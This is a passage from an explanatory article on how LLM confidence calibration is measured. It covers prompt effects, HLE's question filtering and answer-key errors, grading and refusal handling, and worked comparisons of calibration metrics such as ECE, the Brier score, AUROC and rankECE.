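A small change in the prompt's wording can also affect the confidence a model reports. In April 2025 Han and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, using the HLE prompt. It got 96.7% right but had an average confidence of only 84%, and its RMS calibration error was 24%. They then asked it to explain its confidence score as well as its answer. The calibration error fell to 9%, average confidence rose to 90%, and accuracy barely changed. The new prompt eliminated o3's confidence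 scores between 0 and 50, even though o3 ignored the request and never explained its confidence. The other three models' calibration errors did not change, so models other than o3 may be much less sensitive to such changes in wording.

Confidence also depends on whether an answer is presented as the model's own or the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested this on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families by placing the same answer to an MMLU question in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The gap varied widely between models, and with stated percentages it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and under 2 for Llama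 3.1 70B.

The paper recommends presenting the answer as the user's, because this also improved calibration. That improvement is harder to interpret than the difference in confidence. The models rated all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers they rated were wrong, and almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved calibration. On a benchmark where a model gets 90% of its own answers right, presenting those answers as the user's could make it underconfident.

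HLE collects a model's confidence in the same response as its answer, whereas *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* collects it by sending the model's response back to it under the label "Proposed Answer". This difference matters when comparing studies, because a model could get different calibration scores from the two methods even if its answers were the same.

Twenty of the 33 models in Cacioli's Atlas had also taken a separate test of 524 items, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Cacioli measured discrimination on both tests with AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.00. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the 524-item test, yet its stated percentages on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77, among the better results.

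The tests differed in both questions and format, so the Atlas cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from each. With only 20 models, the result is also compatible with a true correlation of around 0.4 in either direction. But it does rule out a correlation strong enough for either test to reliably stand in for the other.

### What a stated percentage shows

These results could mean that a stated percentage shows only how a model follows an instruction to produce percentages. The o3 result is consistent with this, since a request that o3 did not carry out still changed its numbers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) argues that models have useful information about whether they are right, but that their stated confidence does not reflect it. Kim and Kang's results show that stated confidence can be only weakly related to correctness. When they supplied answers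 for the models to rate, the models gave a correct answer only 6 percentage points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another raised confidence by 11 points.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where they work. They examined the model's internal activations at the line break just after its answer, before it had processed the request for a confidence rating. When they copied those activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence cases did not have this effect. The model had therefore already formed some assessment of its answer,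 and that assessment influenced the confidence it stated.

The assessment was also more than a copy of the token probabilities, which explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. But the token probabilities were slightly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

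A stated percentage probably reflects both what the model knows and how it responds to the prompt, in proportions that vary by model. Even o3's percentages were somewhat informative, since they averaged much lower on HLE than on the easier GSM8K.

One argument for measuring confidence from a model's text is that users see only the text, so a better signal inside the model does not help them if the text conveys the wrong degree of confidence. In experiments with 301 participants, Steyvers and colleagues tested what people infer from the text alone. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved.

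Chatbot users rarely see a percentage, so there is a stronger case for scoring the hedges in a chatbot's wording than its stated numbers. For software that acts on a confidence field, the stated number is the right thing to score, however it was produced.

### What a benchmark must fix in advance

Kim and Kang end with a checklist for reporting confidence, which includes the full prompt and the exact answer that the model rated. Their advice and the other results here imply that a benchmark should settle these points before it tests any model:

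- whether confidence refers to the particular answer or to the success rate on the question
- the exact wording of the request, including what the ends of the scale mean
- whether the number comes before or after the reasoning, and in the same response as the answer or a later one
- whether the prompt presents the answer as the model's own
- the sampling settings, and the number of responses per question
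- for token probabilities, the text in front of the answer and the formula for combining tokens
- for hedging, the model that rates the prose and its instructions
- what to do when a response contains no usable number

The order matters because a developer who chose the wording after seeing the results could have reported either 24% or 9% for o3 on GSM8K.

If a benchmark includes closed models, the most practical method is to ask each model to state its confidence as a percentage in the same response as its answer. This requires little extra computation and works on nearly every model. The same prompt will not suit every model equally well, so the benchmark should run a second wording on some of the questions and publish both scores. Anyone who plans to use a confidence cutoff in a product should set it with the product's own prompt, since Kim and Kang found that corrections fitted in one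 context did not carry over to another.

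## How questions are chosen and answers are graded

Even with a fixed prompt, a model's calibration score depends on which questions are in the benchmark and how the answers are graded. Either can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy in a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions, or hide the gap in a model that is poorly calibrated on them.

### Questions that models have already failed

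A model that gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 of them right is calibrated. If a benchmark builder keeps only the 200 questions it missed, the same model shows 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. Dawid's guarantee excludes this case because the builder chose the questions by looking at the outcomes.

HLE used a filter of this kind. According to Scale Labs, a short-answer question passed only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if those models did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed and went to human reviewers. The models used in the filter were therefore bound to score close to zero on the finished benchmark, apart from lucky guesses and answers that vary between attempts. When accuracy is that low, the calibration error measures little more than the model's average confidence.

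Model A from the earlier example was calibrated, and it missed 8 questions at 90% confidence and 12 at 40%. On those 20 questions alone, its average confidence is 60% and its accuracy is zero, so it looks 60 points overconfident. Model B, which was 99% confident in every answer, looks 99 points overconfident. A filtered benchmark can therefore reward a model for being less sure of its wrong answers, but it can't show whether the model is calibrated on ordinary questions.

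The effect is weaker for models that were not used to filter the questions. Suppose a second model is also 80% confident and 80% accurate on the original 1,000 questions. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, it will get about 160 of the 200 filtered questions right and still look calibrated. In practice, models tend to fail on some of the same questions. If the second model gets only 100 of the 200 right, it looks 30 points overconfident, because nothing in the questions indicates that another model failed on them.

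Phan and colleagues reported results for four models that had been used as filters (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) and four that had not. Calibration errors ranged from 83% to 89% in the first group and from 73% to 87% in the second. The difference is in the expected direction, but the ranges overlap and the models differ in other ways, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The much lower errors of newer models on the HLE leaderboard may be partly due to the same cause, since their mistakes probably overlap less with those of the 2024 models used to filter the questions.

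### Hard questions and easy ones

A benchmark can also vary difficulty without using any model's failures to choose questions. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, did this with a test called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and current age and asks the model to guess their age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare the model's stated probability with the actual one instead of relying on correctness labels that depend partly on luck.

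Across 11 models, average confidence on the 1-year questions, the hardest, was 34.2%, about 25 points above the actual probability of being right (9.6%). On the 20-year questions, the easiest, average confidence was 80.5%, which was 11.5 points below the actual probability (92.0%). On a test with equal numbers of each, the models would look overconfident by 6.5 points. With three 20-year questions for every 1-year question, they would look underconfident by about 2.5 points.

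Psychologists have long called this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does, so it doesn't require a special bias. The size of the effect varied greatly across models. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty, so its confidence hardly changed, while DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence barely rose.

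R1's result may partly reflect memory. An automated check found clear use of specific life-table values in 72% of its responses, compared with 22% across all the models. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only responses with no sign of such use. LifeEval's preregistered plan was to mark each guess as inside or outside the range, but the researchers later switched to actuarial probabilities, which seems an improvement.

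How hard a question is depends on the model. On the study's set of logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school entrance test, Llama 3.1 70B got 38% right with an average confidence of 90%. OpenAI's o3 got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%. On the same questions, Llama looked 51 points overconfident and o3 looked 15 points underconfident.

### Errors in the answer key

If a model is always right and always certain, but 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, its measured accuracy is 90% and it appears to be 10 points overconfident. Errors in the key usually make a model look less accurate and more overconfident than it is, because they cause right answers to be marked wrong. They rarely cause a wrong answer to be marked right, since the model would have to make the same mistake as the key.

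Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, because nearly any model that knows the subject will fail a question whose key is wrong. HLE's filter sent 13,000 of 70,000 submissions on to reviewers. If 3% of the submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed the filter, they would have made up 16% of the questions reviewers received.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit by FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science. Using human reviewers and AI-assisted analysis, FutureHouse estimated that published literature contradicts about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers or shows them to be misleading. It attributed the errors partly to the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer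 fully. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

Phan and colleagues, the HLE team, responded with their own review. They estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of biology, chemistry and health questions, or 25% under a rule that relied on a single reviewer. Their estimate for the whole benchmark was 15.4%. Some of these disagreements may be the reviewer's mistake rather than an error in the key, but even the lower figures are large compared with the accuracy differences between neighboring models on the leaderboard.

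The team also started HLE-Rolling, a version it keeps correcting with feedback from outside experts. The September 2026 release fixed errors and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve set. A change in a model's calibration error between the two versions could therefore come from corrected answer keys, harder questions or both.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, measured what corrections do to the scores. They checked all 2,500 questions, left 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision. The last two columns of this table cover only questions whose wording or answer changed:

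| Calibration error | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 32% | 59% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 36% | 63% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56% | 46% | 70% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 49% | 74% | 45% |
| Grok 4.1 | 73% | 63% | 83% | 47% |

On the full set, the revisions reduced each model's calibration error by between an eighth and a fifth and hardly changed the order of the models. Flawed questions therefore explain part of the high calibration errors on HLE, but probably not most of them, unless the 689 uncertain questions contain many more mistakes.

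The table doesn't isolate the effect of wrong keys, because many revisions also made the question clearer and so easier to answer. The checking process may have favored the models too. Zhai and colleagues sampled answers from several leading models to find questions where the answers differed from the key, so they were more likely to catch a wrong key that had lowered the models' scores than one that had raised them. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested, although Qwen3-Max gained no more than the others.

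### Errors by the grader

HLE uses another language model, o3-mini, to extract the final answer and confidence from each response and check whether the answer matches the key. Scale Labs notes that a different grader or prompt could change the result in edge cases, such as when an answer is rounded, but gives no error rate.

Even a small rate of grading errors affects strong and weak models differently. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A calibrated model with a true accuracy of 90% gets a measured accuracy of 86% and looks 4 points overconfident. A calibrated model with a true accuracy of 10% gets 14% and looks 4 points underconfident. At 50%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. A benchmark can estimate these error rates by having people regrade a random sample of responses from each model, including some that the grader accepted.

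### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some responses contain no answer or no confidence, and the evaluator has to decide what to do with them. Suppose a model would give 90% confidence to every answer on a test of 100 four-option questions. It would get 72 of the 80 easier questions right and 8 of the 20 harder ones, so it would be 10 points overconfident. Now suppose it refuses the 20 harder questions:

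| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| Score them as random guesses at 25% | 77% | 77% | 0 | 0.110 |
| Score them as wrong at 50% | 72% | 82% | +10 points | 0.122 |
| Score them as wrong at 100% | 72% | 92% | +20 points | 0.272 |

ConfidenceBench, from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, counts a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which only partly removes the reward for refusing hard questions. The Brier score penalizes these guesses, but they are perfectly calibrated on average, so a model that refused every question would have an expected ECE of zero.

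A refusal doesn't always mean that the model is unsure. Most refusals on ConfidenceBench were responses to questions about exact wording in well-known books, and most of those refusals were on copyright grounds. GPT-5 Nano refused or gave an unreadable answer 18.7% of the time, while the Claude models almost never did. Scoring a copyright refusal as an honest guess wrongly treats it as the model's judgment of its own knowledge.

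Dropping responses can also change which questions count for every model, even when only a few models made formatting errors. LifeEval discarded unreadable responses and 54 that hedged with phrases such as "maybe", then kept only the questions for which all 11 models had given a usable answer. Every model was therefore scored on the same questions, but the set of LSAT puzzles shrank from 230 to 86.

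Phan and colleagues document that the HLE grading prompt has the grader enter 100 when a response has no confidence score. This default may discourage developers from letting a model skip the score, but it treats a formatting failure as complete certainty. The leaderboard does not show how often this happens.

A default confidence value can also produce a false finding. For the first version of the Metacognitive Profile Atlas, the program that read the responses entered 50 wherever it found no confidence value, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B. Cacioli reported that the model's confidence was unusually variable and barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.530, and presented this as a distinct kind of failure. On the 518 usable answers with a genuine confidence value, the AUROC is 0.800.

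The default confidence of 50%, used when a response had no number, hid the signal in the numbers the model did state. The model was right about 90% of the time whether or not it stated a number. AUROC compares random right answers with random wrong ones. In about 43% of these comparisons, both answers would have had the default and tied. In another 45%, only one had the default, so the result depended mainly on which response was missing its number. Only about 12% of the comparisons were between two stated numbers. The default would also have ruined a calibration score, since 980 answers with 50% confidence and 90% accuracy look 40 points underconfident.

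Cacioli withdrew the finding, along with a conclusion, based on the same values, that training mattered more than size in OpenAI's models. The corrected figure is not fully reliable either. The share of missing numbers ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, so the remaining answers are not a random sample. The error was discovered because the raw responses, the code and the number of defaults per model were public. For every dataset of stated confidence, Cacioli now recommends reporting how many values the software filled in for each model and excluding those values from the analysis.

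The program can also extract the wrong number. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes a provisional confidence during its reasoning, and the Atlas's program took the first confidence it found. On 82 questions, the first number differed from the final one, averaging 82.0 instead of 87.4. The effect on R1's AUROC was negligible, but a model that revised its confidence more often could get a misleading score.

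### Answers that are not simply right or wrong

All of this assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. Phan and colleagues enforced that by banning open-ended questions from HLE.

Longer answers have no agreed correctness label because they can be partly correct, and benchmarks can score that in different ways. Suppose a question asks for five causes of an event, and a model names three of them with 60% confidence. If the benchmark gives proportional credit, the label is 0.6, which matches the model's confidence. If only a complete answer counts, the label is 0 and the model looks overconfident. If the pass mark is half, the label is 1 and the model looks underconfident. The usual request for "the probability that your answer is correct" does not specify which of these labels the model should predict. LifeEval could use fractional labels because each one is the probability of a definite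 event, but a grade of three out of five is not such a probability unless the evaluator defines it as one.

An evaluator can state the pass mark in the prompt to make clear what the model's confidence refers to. Alternatively, the evaluator can split a long answer into separate claims and compare the model's confidence in each one with whether it is true. This suits factual writing, but someone has to decide what counts as a single claim, and an answer made up entirely of true claims can still leave out the important point.

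Questions with several right answers are easier to handle, as long as the key can list them all. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers each. A typical question asks for one person who won a certain award between two given years. The researchers had to limit the benchmark to six areas where a complete list was feasible, and ten experts checked the lists by hand. If a list left out a right answer, a model that gave it would be marked wrong, just as with a wrong key.

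These questions are a particular problem for repeated sampling, which treats agreement between responses as confidence. If a model names acetaminophen in 6 of 20 responses to a question about headache drugs and ibuprofen in 12, it is right 90% of the time, but its confidence in acetaminophen comes out at 30%. The results for Llama 3.1 70B show the effect at scale:

| | One right answer | Six right answers |
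|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from repeated sampling | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |

With repeated sampling, the model goes from 3 points overconfident to 26 points underconfident. With stated confidence, it goes from 47 points overconfident to 31, but this apparent improvement is mostly because the questions are easier. So whether calibration appears to improve or worsen depends on how the evaluator obtains the confidence.

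Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the different answers a model gives, instead of using only the probability of one. In their tests, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than existing methods on mixed questions, and also worked well on questions with one right answer. But the sum describes the model's set of likely answers, not the answer a user receives. If a model splits its probability between a right date and a wrong one, adding the two gives high confidence to both.

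## The metrics and what each one rewards

Once every answer has a confidence and a correctness label, the evaluator still has to choose a metric, and the choice can change which model looks best. The table applies five common metrics to models A, B and C from the earlier example and to a new model, D, which matches the earlier case of errors that cancel. D gets 35 of 50 answers right at 90% confidence and 45 of 50 right at 70%. All four models have an accuracy of 80%.

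| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence gap | 0 | +0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.20 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.196 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

The best possible value is 0 for the first four metrics and 1 for AUROC. In the formulas below, s<sub>i</sub> is the confidence in answer i, y<sub>i</sub> is its correctness label (1 or 0) and n is the number of answers.

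### Confidence gap, ECE and RMS calibration error

As a formula, the confidence gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)$$

Scale Labs describes good calibration on HLE as 50% accuracy paired with 50% confidence. A calibrated model has a gap of 0, but so does D, whose confidence is 20 points off on every answer.

ECE avoids that problem by comparing confidence with accuracy separately in each bin. If bin k holds n<sub>k</sub> answers with average confidence conf<sub>k</sub> and accuracy acc<sub>k</sub>, then

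$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\text{conf}_k - \text{acc}_k\right|$$

A has two occupied bins, and confidence equals accuracy in both, so its ECE is 0. B and C each have one occupied bin, and their ECEs are 0.19 and 0, respectively. D's ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.20.

RMS calibration error squares each bin's distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

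$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,(\text{conf}_k - \text{acc}_k)^2}$$

RMS calibration error equals ECE when every bin is off by the same amount, as with B and D, and is larger otherwise. A model that is perfectly calibrated on 90 answers and off by 50 points on the other 10 has an ECE of 0.05 and an RMS calibration error of 0.16. A model that is off by 5 points everywhere scores 0.05 on both. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer the squared version because it is more sensitive to extreme errors, which tend to do more harm. That preference seems reasonable for a product that acts on every answer above a cutoff.

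The names of these metrics are not standard. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) defines squared ECE without taking the square root, which would give B a score of 0.036 instead of 0.19. TorchMetrics, a widely used software library, offers the absolute and RMS versions and a third that reports only the error in the worst bin, according to its *Calibration Error* documentation page.

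### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins, because it compares each answer's confidence directly with its label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

These are the calculations for the three models:

- **A:** (72 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9² + 8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.12
- **B:** (80 × 0.01² + 20 × 0.99²) / 100 = 0.196
- **C:** (80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.16

Nearly all of B's score comes from its 20 wrong answers, each with a squared error of 0.98. Brier's original 1950 version added up the squared differences for both outcomes, right and wrong, which doubles every score. B's score would be 0.392 in a study that uses that version.

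The score mixes calibration with other things, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Group the answers by confidence value, and let s<sub>k</sub> be the value in group k, a<sub>k</sub> the accuracy in that group and a the overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(s_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

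The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The discrimination term measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and it is subtracted because this variation is useful. For A, the discrimination term is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The difficulty term depends only on accuracy and is largest when accuracy is 50%.

| | Calibration | Discrimination | Difficulty | Brier score |
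|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.036 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.196 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

D gets some credit for discrimination even though it is less accurate at 90% confidence than at 70%. The discrimination term rewards any difference in accuracy between the groups, in either direction, because a user who knew about the pattern could exploit it.

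The Brier score splits exactly into the three terms only if each group contains a single confidence value. Stated percentages can be grouped this way because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. Token probabilities are almost all different, so the evaluator has to use bins, and the terms no longer add up exactly to the score.

### Why the Brier score is proper and ECE is not

A proper scoring rule gives a model no reason to misstate its confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states confidence s, its expected Brier score is

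$$0.7(1-s)^2 + 0.3s^2 = (s-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

A model with a 70% chance of being right gets its best expected Brier score, 0.21, by stating 70% confidence. Lower scores are better, and stating 90% scores 0.25 while stating 100% scores 0.30. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that stating any probability other than the true one gives a worse expected score. The logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. However, it is awkward for stated percentages because a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the whole score infinite.

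Expected calibration error (ECE) does not reward a model for showing which of its answers are more likely to be right. With unlimited questions, a model that reports its true chance of being right on each answer gets the best possible score, 0, but so does a model that reports its overall accuracy every time.

On a test of ordinary size, a model can get a worse ECE by reporting its confidence honestly. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 90% chance of answering each of 80 new questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of another 20. If it reports those probabilities, its expected ECE is just under 0.04, because chance will rarely give it exactly 72 and 8 correct answers. If it reports 80% for every question, the chance deviations in the two groups partly cancel, and its expected ECE is just under 0.03, even though its reports now hide the difference between the groups. The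 Brier score is better for the honest report, with an expected 0.12 against 0.16.

### AUROC

AUROC ignores the confidence values themselves and uses only the order in which they put right and wrong answers. Ties count as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

A has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which make 1,600 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 72 × 12 = 864 of them and lower confidence in 8 × 8 = 64, and the other 672 are ties. AUROC counts each tie as half, so A scores (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75. For B and C every pair is a tie, so both score 0.5. D scores 0.34, which is worse than chance, because its wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than its right ones.

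AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it doesn't measure overconfidence. The earlier variant of A, with confidences of 99% and 95%, would have the same AUROC as A, 0.75, but an ECE of 0.18 instead of 0.

### Choices hidden in a binned score

Two evaluators can compute ECE from the same answers and get different results, because the formula does not say how to form the bins.

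The number of bins matters because errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose 20 answers fall in a bin that runs from 80% to 90%:

| | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 82% | 10 | 10 | 100% | 18 points too low |
| Confidence 88% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 18 points too high |
| Whole bin | 20 | 17 | 85% | 0 |

Average confidence and accuracy in the bin are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though every confidence in it is off by 18 points. Merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged. With a single bin, ECE equals the size of the confidence gap. D's ECE falls from 0.20 to 0 if the evaluator uses two bins split at 50%, because all of D's answers are then in the same bin.

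Roelofs and colleagues also describe a variant that compares each answer's confidence, instead of the bin's average, with the bin's accuracy. It never gives a lower score than the usual formula, but in this example it gives an error of only 3 points, since 82% and 88% are both 3 points from 85%. Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but they leave fewer answers in each bin, which makes the measured accuracies noisier and tends to push the score up.

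The second choice is where to put the bin edges. Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 bins of equal width as the most popular setting. Language models often state confidences between 80% and 100%, which puts almost all the answers in two or three equal-width bins and leaves the rest nearly empty. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers. In simulations based on image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave estimates closer to the true calibration error than equal-width bins did.

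Those classifiers rarely gave two images the same confidence, but language models very often give the same confidence to many answers. All 100 of C's answers are tied at 80%, so if an evaluator sorts them into ten bins of ten, the contents of each bin depend on how the software orders ties. If every bin gets eight right answers and two wrong ones, the ECE is 0. If all the right answers come first, eight bins have 100% accuracy and two have 0%, and the ECE is 0.32. An evaluator who uses equal-count bins on stated percentages should keep tied answers in the same bin.

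Equal-width bins have a smaller version of the same problem, since stated confidences often fall exactly on a bin edge. Some software puts a 90% answer in the bin below the edge, and some puts it in the bin above.

These details can change which correction method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues used calibration scores to choose among three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers. Choosing by the standard binned ECE matched the choice based on their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers, while choosing by their own version of ECE matched it for seven. Their version uses equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy stops rising steadily from bin to bin. This assumes that a model's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises, which would be wrong for a model like D.

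### How HLE's calibration error is computed

Scale Labs states that HLE uses an implementation of RMS calibration error from a 2022 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with the default settings. A Python library for detecting unfamiliar inputs contains a port of a calibration function from one of Hendrycks's code repositories, published in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*. With its defaults, the function works as follows:

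1. It sorts the answers from lowest to highest confidence.
2. It cuts the sorted list into bins of 100 answers. Any remainder joins the last bin.
3. For each bin except the last, it squares the difference between average confidence and accuracy and multiplies the result by the bin's share of all answers.
4. It adds up these numbers and takes the square root.

The exception in step 3 looks like a programming mistake, because the loop stops one bin early. The last bin holds the most confident answers, where overconfidence matters most. The function still counts these answers in the total it divides by, so it in effect treats them as perfectly calibrated.

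On a test with 100 to 199 questions, the function skips the only bin. Models A, B and C would all get an error of 0, and so would a model that was 100% confident and always wrong. On HLE's 2,500 questions, the function would skip the 100 answers with the highest confidence, or 4%. This matters little when the error is large, because a reported 80% could be at most 82% with the last bin included. But a reported 20%, like that of the second-placed model on the leaderboard, could be as high as 28%.

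HLE's own script could differ from the port, but published results suggest that it also leaves out the most confident answers. When Han and colleagues replaced models' confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100, they published the resulting errors. For random confidence and accuracy a, a function that counts every bin should give about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - a\right)^2}$$

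| | Accuracy | Every bin counted | Top 100 answers skipped | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 43% | 40% | 39% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 51% | 48% | 45% |

The published errors are all 4 to 6 points below what a full count would give, which is more than random variation is likely to explain. They are also slightly lower than we would expect if 100 answers were skipped. A few missing responses could explain that, since a test with 2,480 usable responses would have 180 answers in its last bin.

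Readers cannot check HLE's calibration score against Han and colleagues' plot of HLE calibration, because the plot uses ten equal-width bins. They also cannot safely compare the score with an RMS calibration error from TorchMetrics, which uses equal-width bins too. A benchmark can easily fix this by publishing each answer's confidence and label, so that anyone can recompute the score.

### Estimators that avoid fixed bins

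Statisticians have proposed several ways to measure calibration error without choosing bins. Three of them illustrate the main approaches.

**Smooth ECE**, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, replaces bins with a moving average. To estimate accuracy at 85% confidence, it uses all the answers but gives most weight to those with confidence close to 85%. The method chooses the width of the average automatically and produces a smooth reliability diagram. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) objects that it reports a smoothed quantity instead of the calibration error itself.

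Smoothing involves the same trade-off as binning. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* points out that a wider average removes more noise but also blurs real changes in calibration between confidence levels. It recommends cumulative methods instead, which track the running difference between confidence and correctness and so don't require choosing a width.

**rankECE**, which Chatterjee and Barber published in September 2026, compares each answer with its neighbor. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its label, and multiplies neighboring results:

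$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - s_i)(y_{i+1} - s_{i+1})$$

If the model is calibrated, the positive and negative products of the two differences average out to zero. If the model is overconfident in some range, both differences tend to be negative for neighbors in that range, so their product is positive on average. The result estimates the squared calibration error.

The basic formula assumes that no two confidences are equal. For tied answers, Chatterjee and Barber average over every possible order. This gives scores of −0.003 for A, 0.034 for B and −0.002 for C, close to the true values of 0, 0.036 and 0. An individual estimate can be slightly negative, although the expected value never is. On the 20 answers in the bin example above, where ECE finds no error, the estimate is 0.017. The true value is 0.032, so the estimate detects the problem but understates it.

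Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error. They also prove that it comes close to that error on a large enough test, as long as miscalibration does not swing up and down too rapidly as confidence changes. Some condition like this is necessary because no method can estimate calibration error reliably for every possible pattern of miscalibration. In tests on four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, rankECE tracked the reference value better than binned scores did. Ten fixed bins worked well for two of the models and inconsistently for the other two.

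The rankECE metric does not show where on the confidence scale the errors are, or whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. It also estimates only the squared error, which is harder to interpret than ECE's average distance in percentage points.

**V-ECE** measures the improvement from training a second model, called a recalibrator, to correct the first model's confidence. For squared error, the improvement is the drop in Brier score. The best correction for B is to state 80% every time, which lowers its Brier score from 0.196 to 0.16. The difference, 0.036, is Murphy's calibration term.

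For the absolute error that ECE tries to measure, the recalibrator only has to decide whether each confidence is too low or too high:

$$\text{V-ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,(y_i - s_i)$$

d<sub>i</sub> is +1 if the recalibrator would raise the confidence, −1 if it would lower it, and 0 if it would leave it unchanged. For B, a good recalibrator lowers every confidence, so the formula gives 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19.

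The recalibrator does not use the labels of the answers it is tested on. A poor recalibrator therefore leaves some miscalibration undetected but does not add any, so on average V-ECE cannot exceed the true error. Binned ECE can exceed it on average, because it measures accuracy and error on the same answers and so counts some noise as miscalibration.

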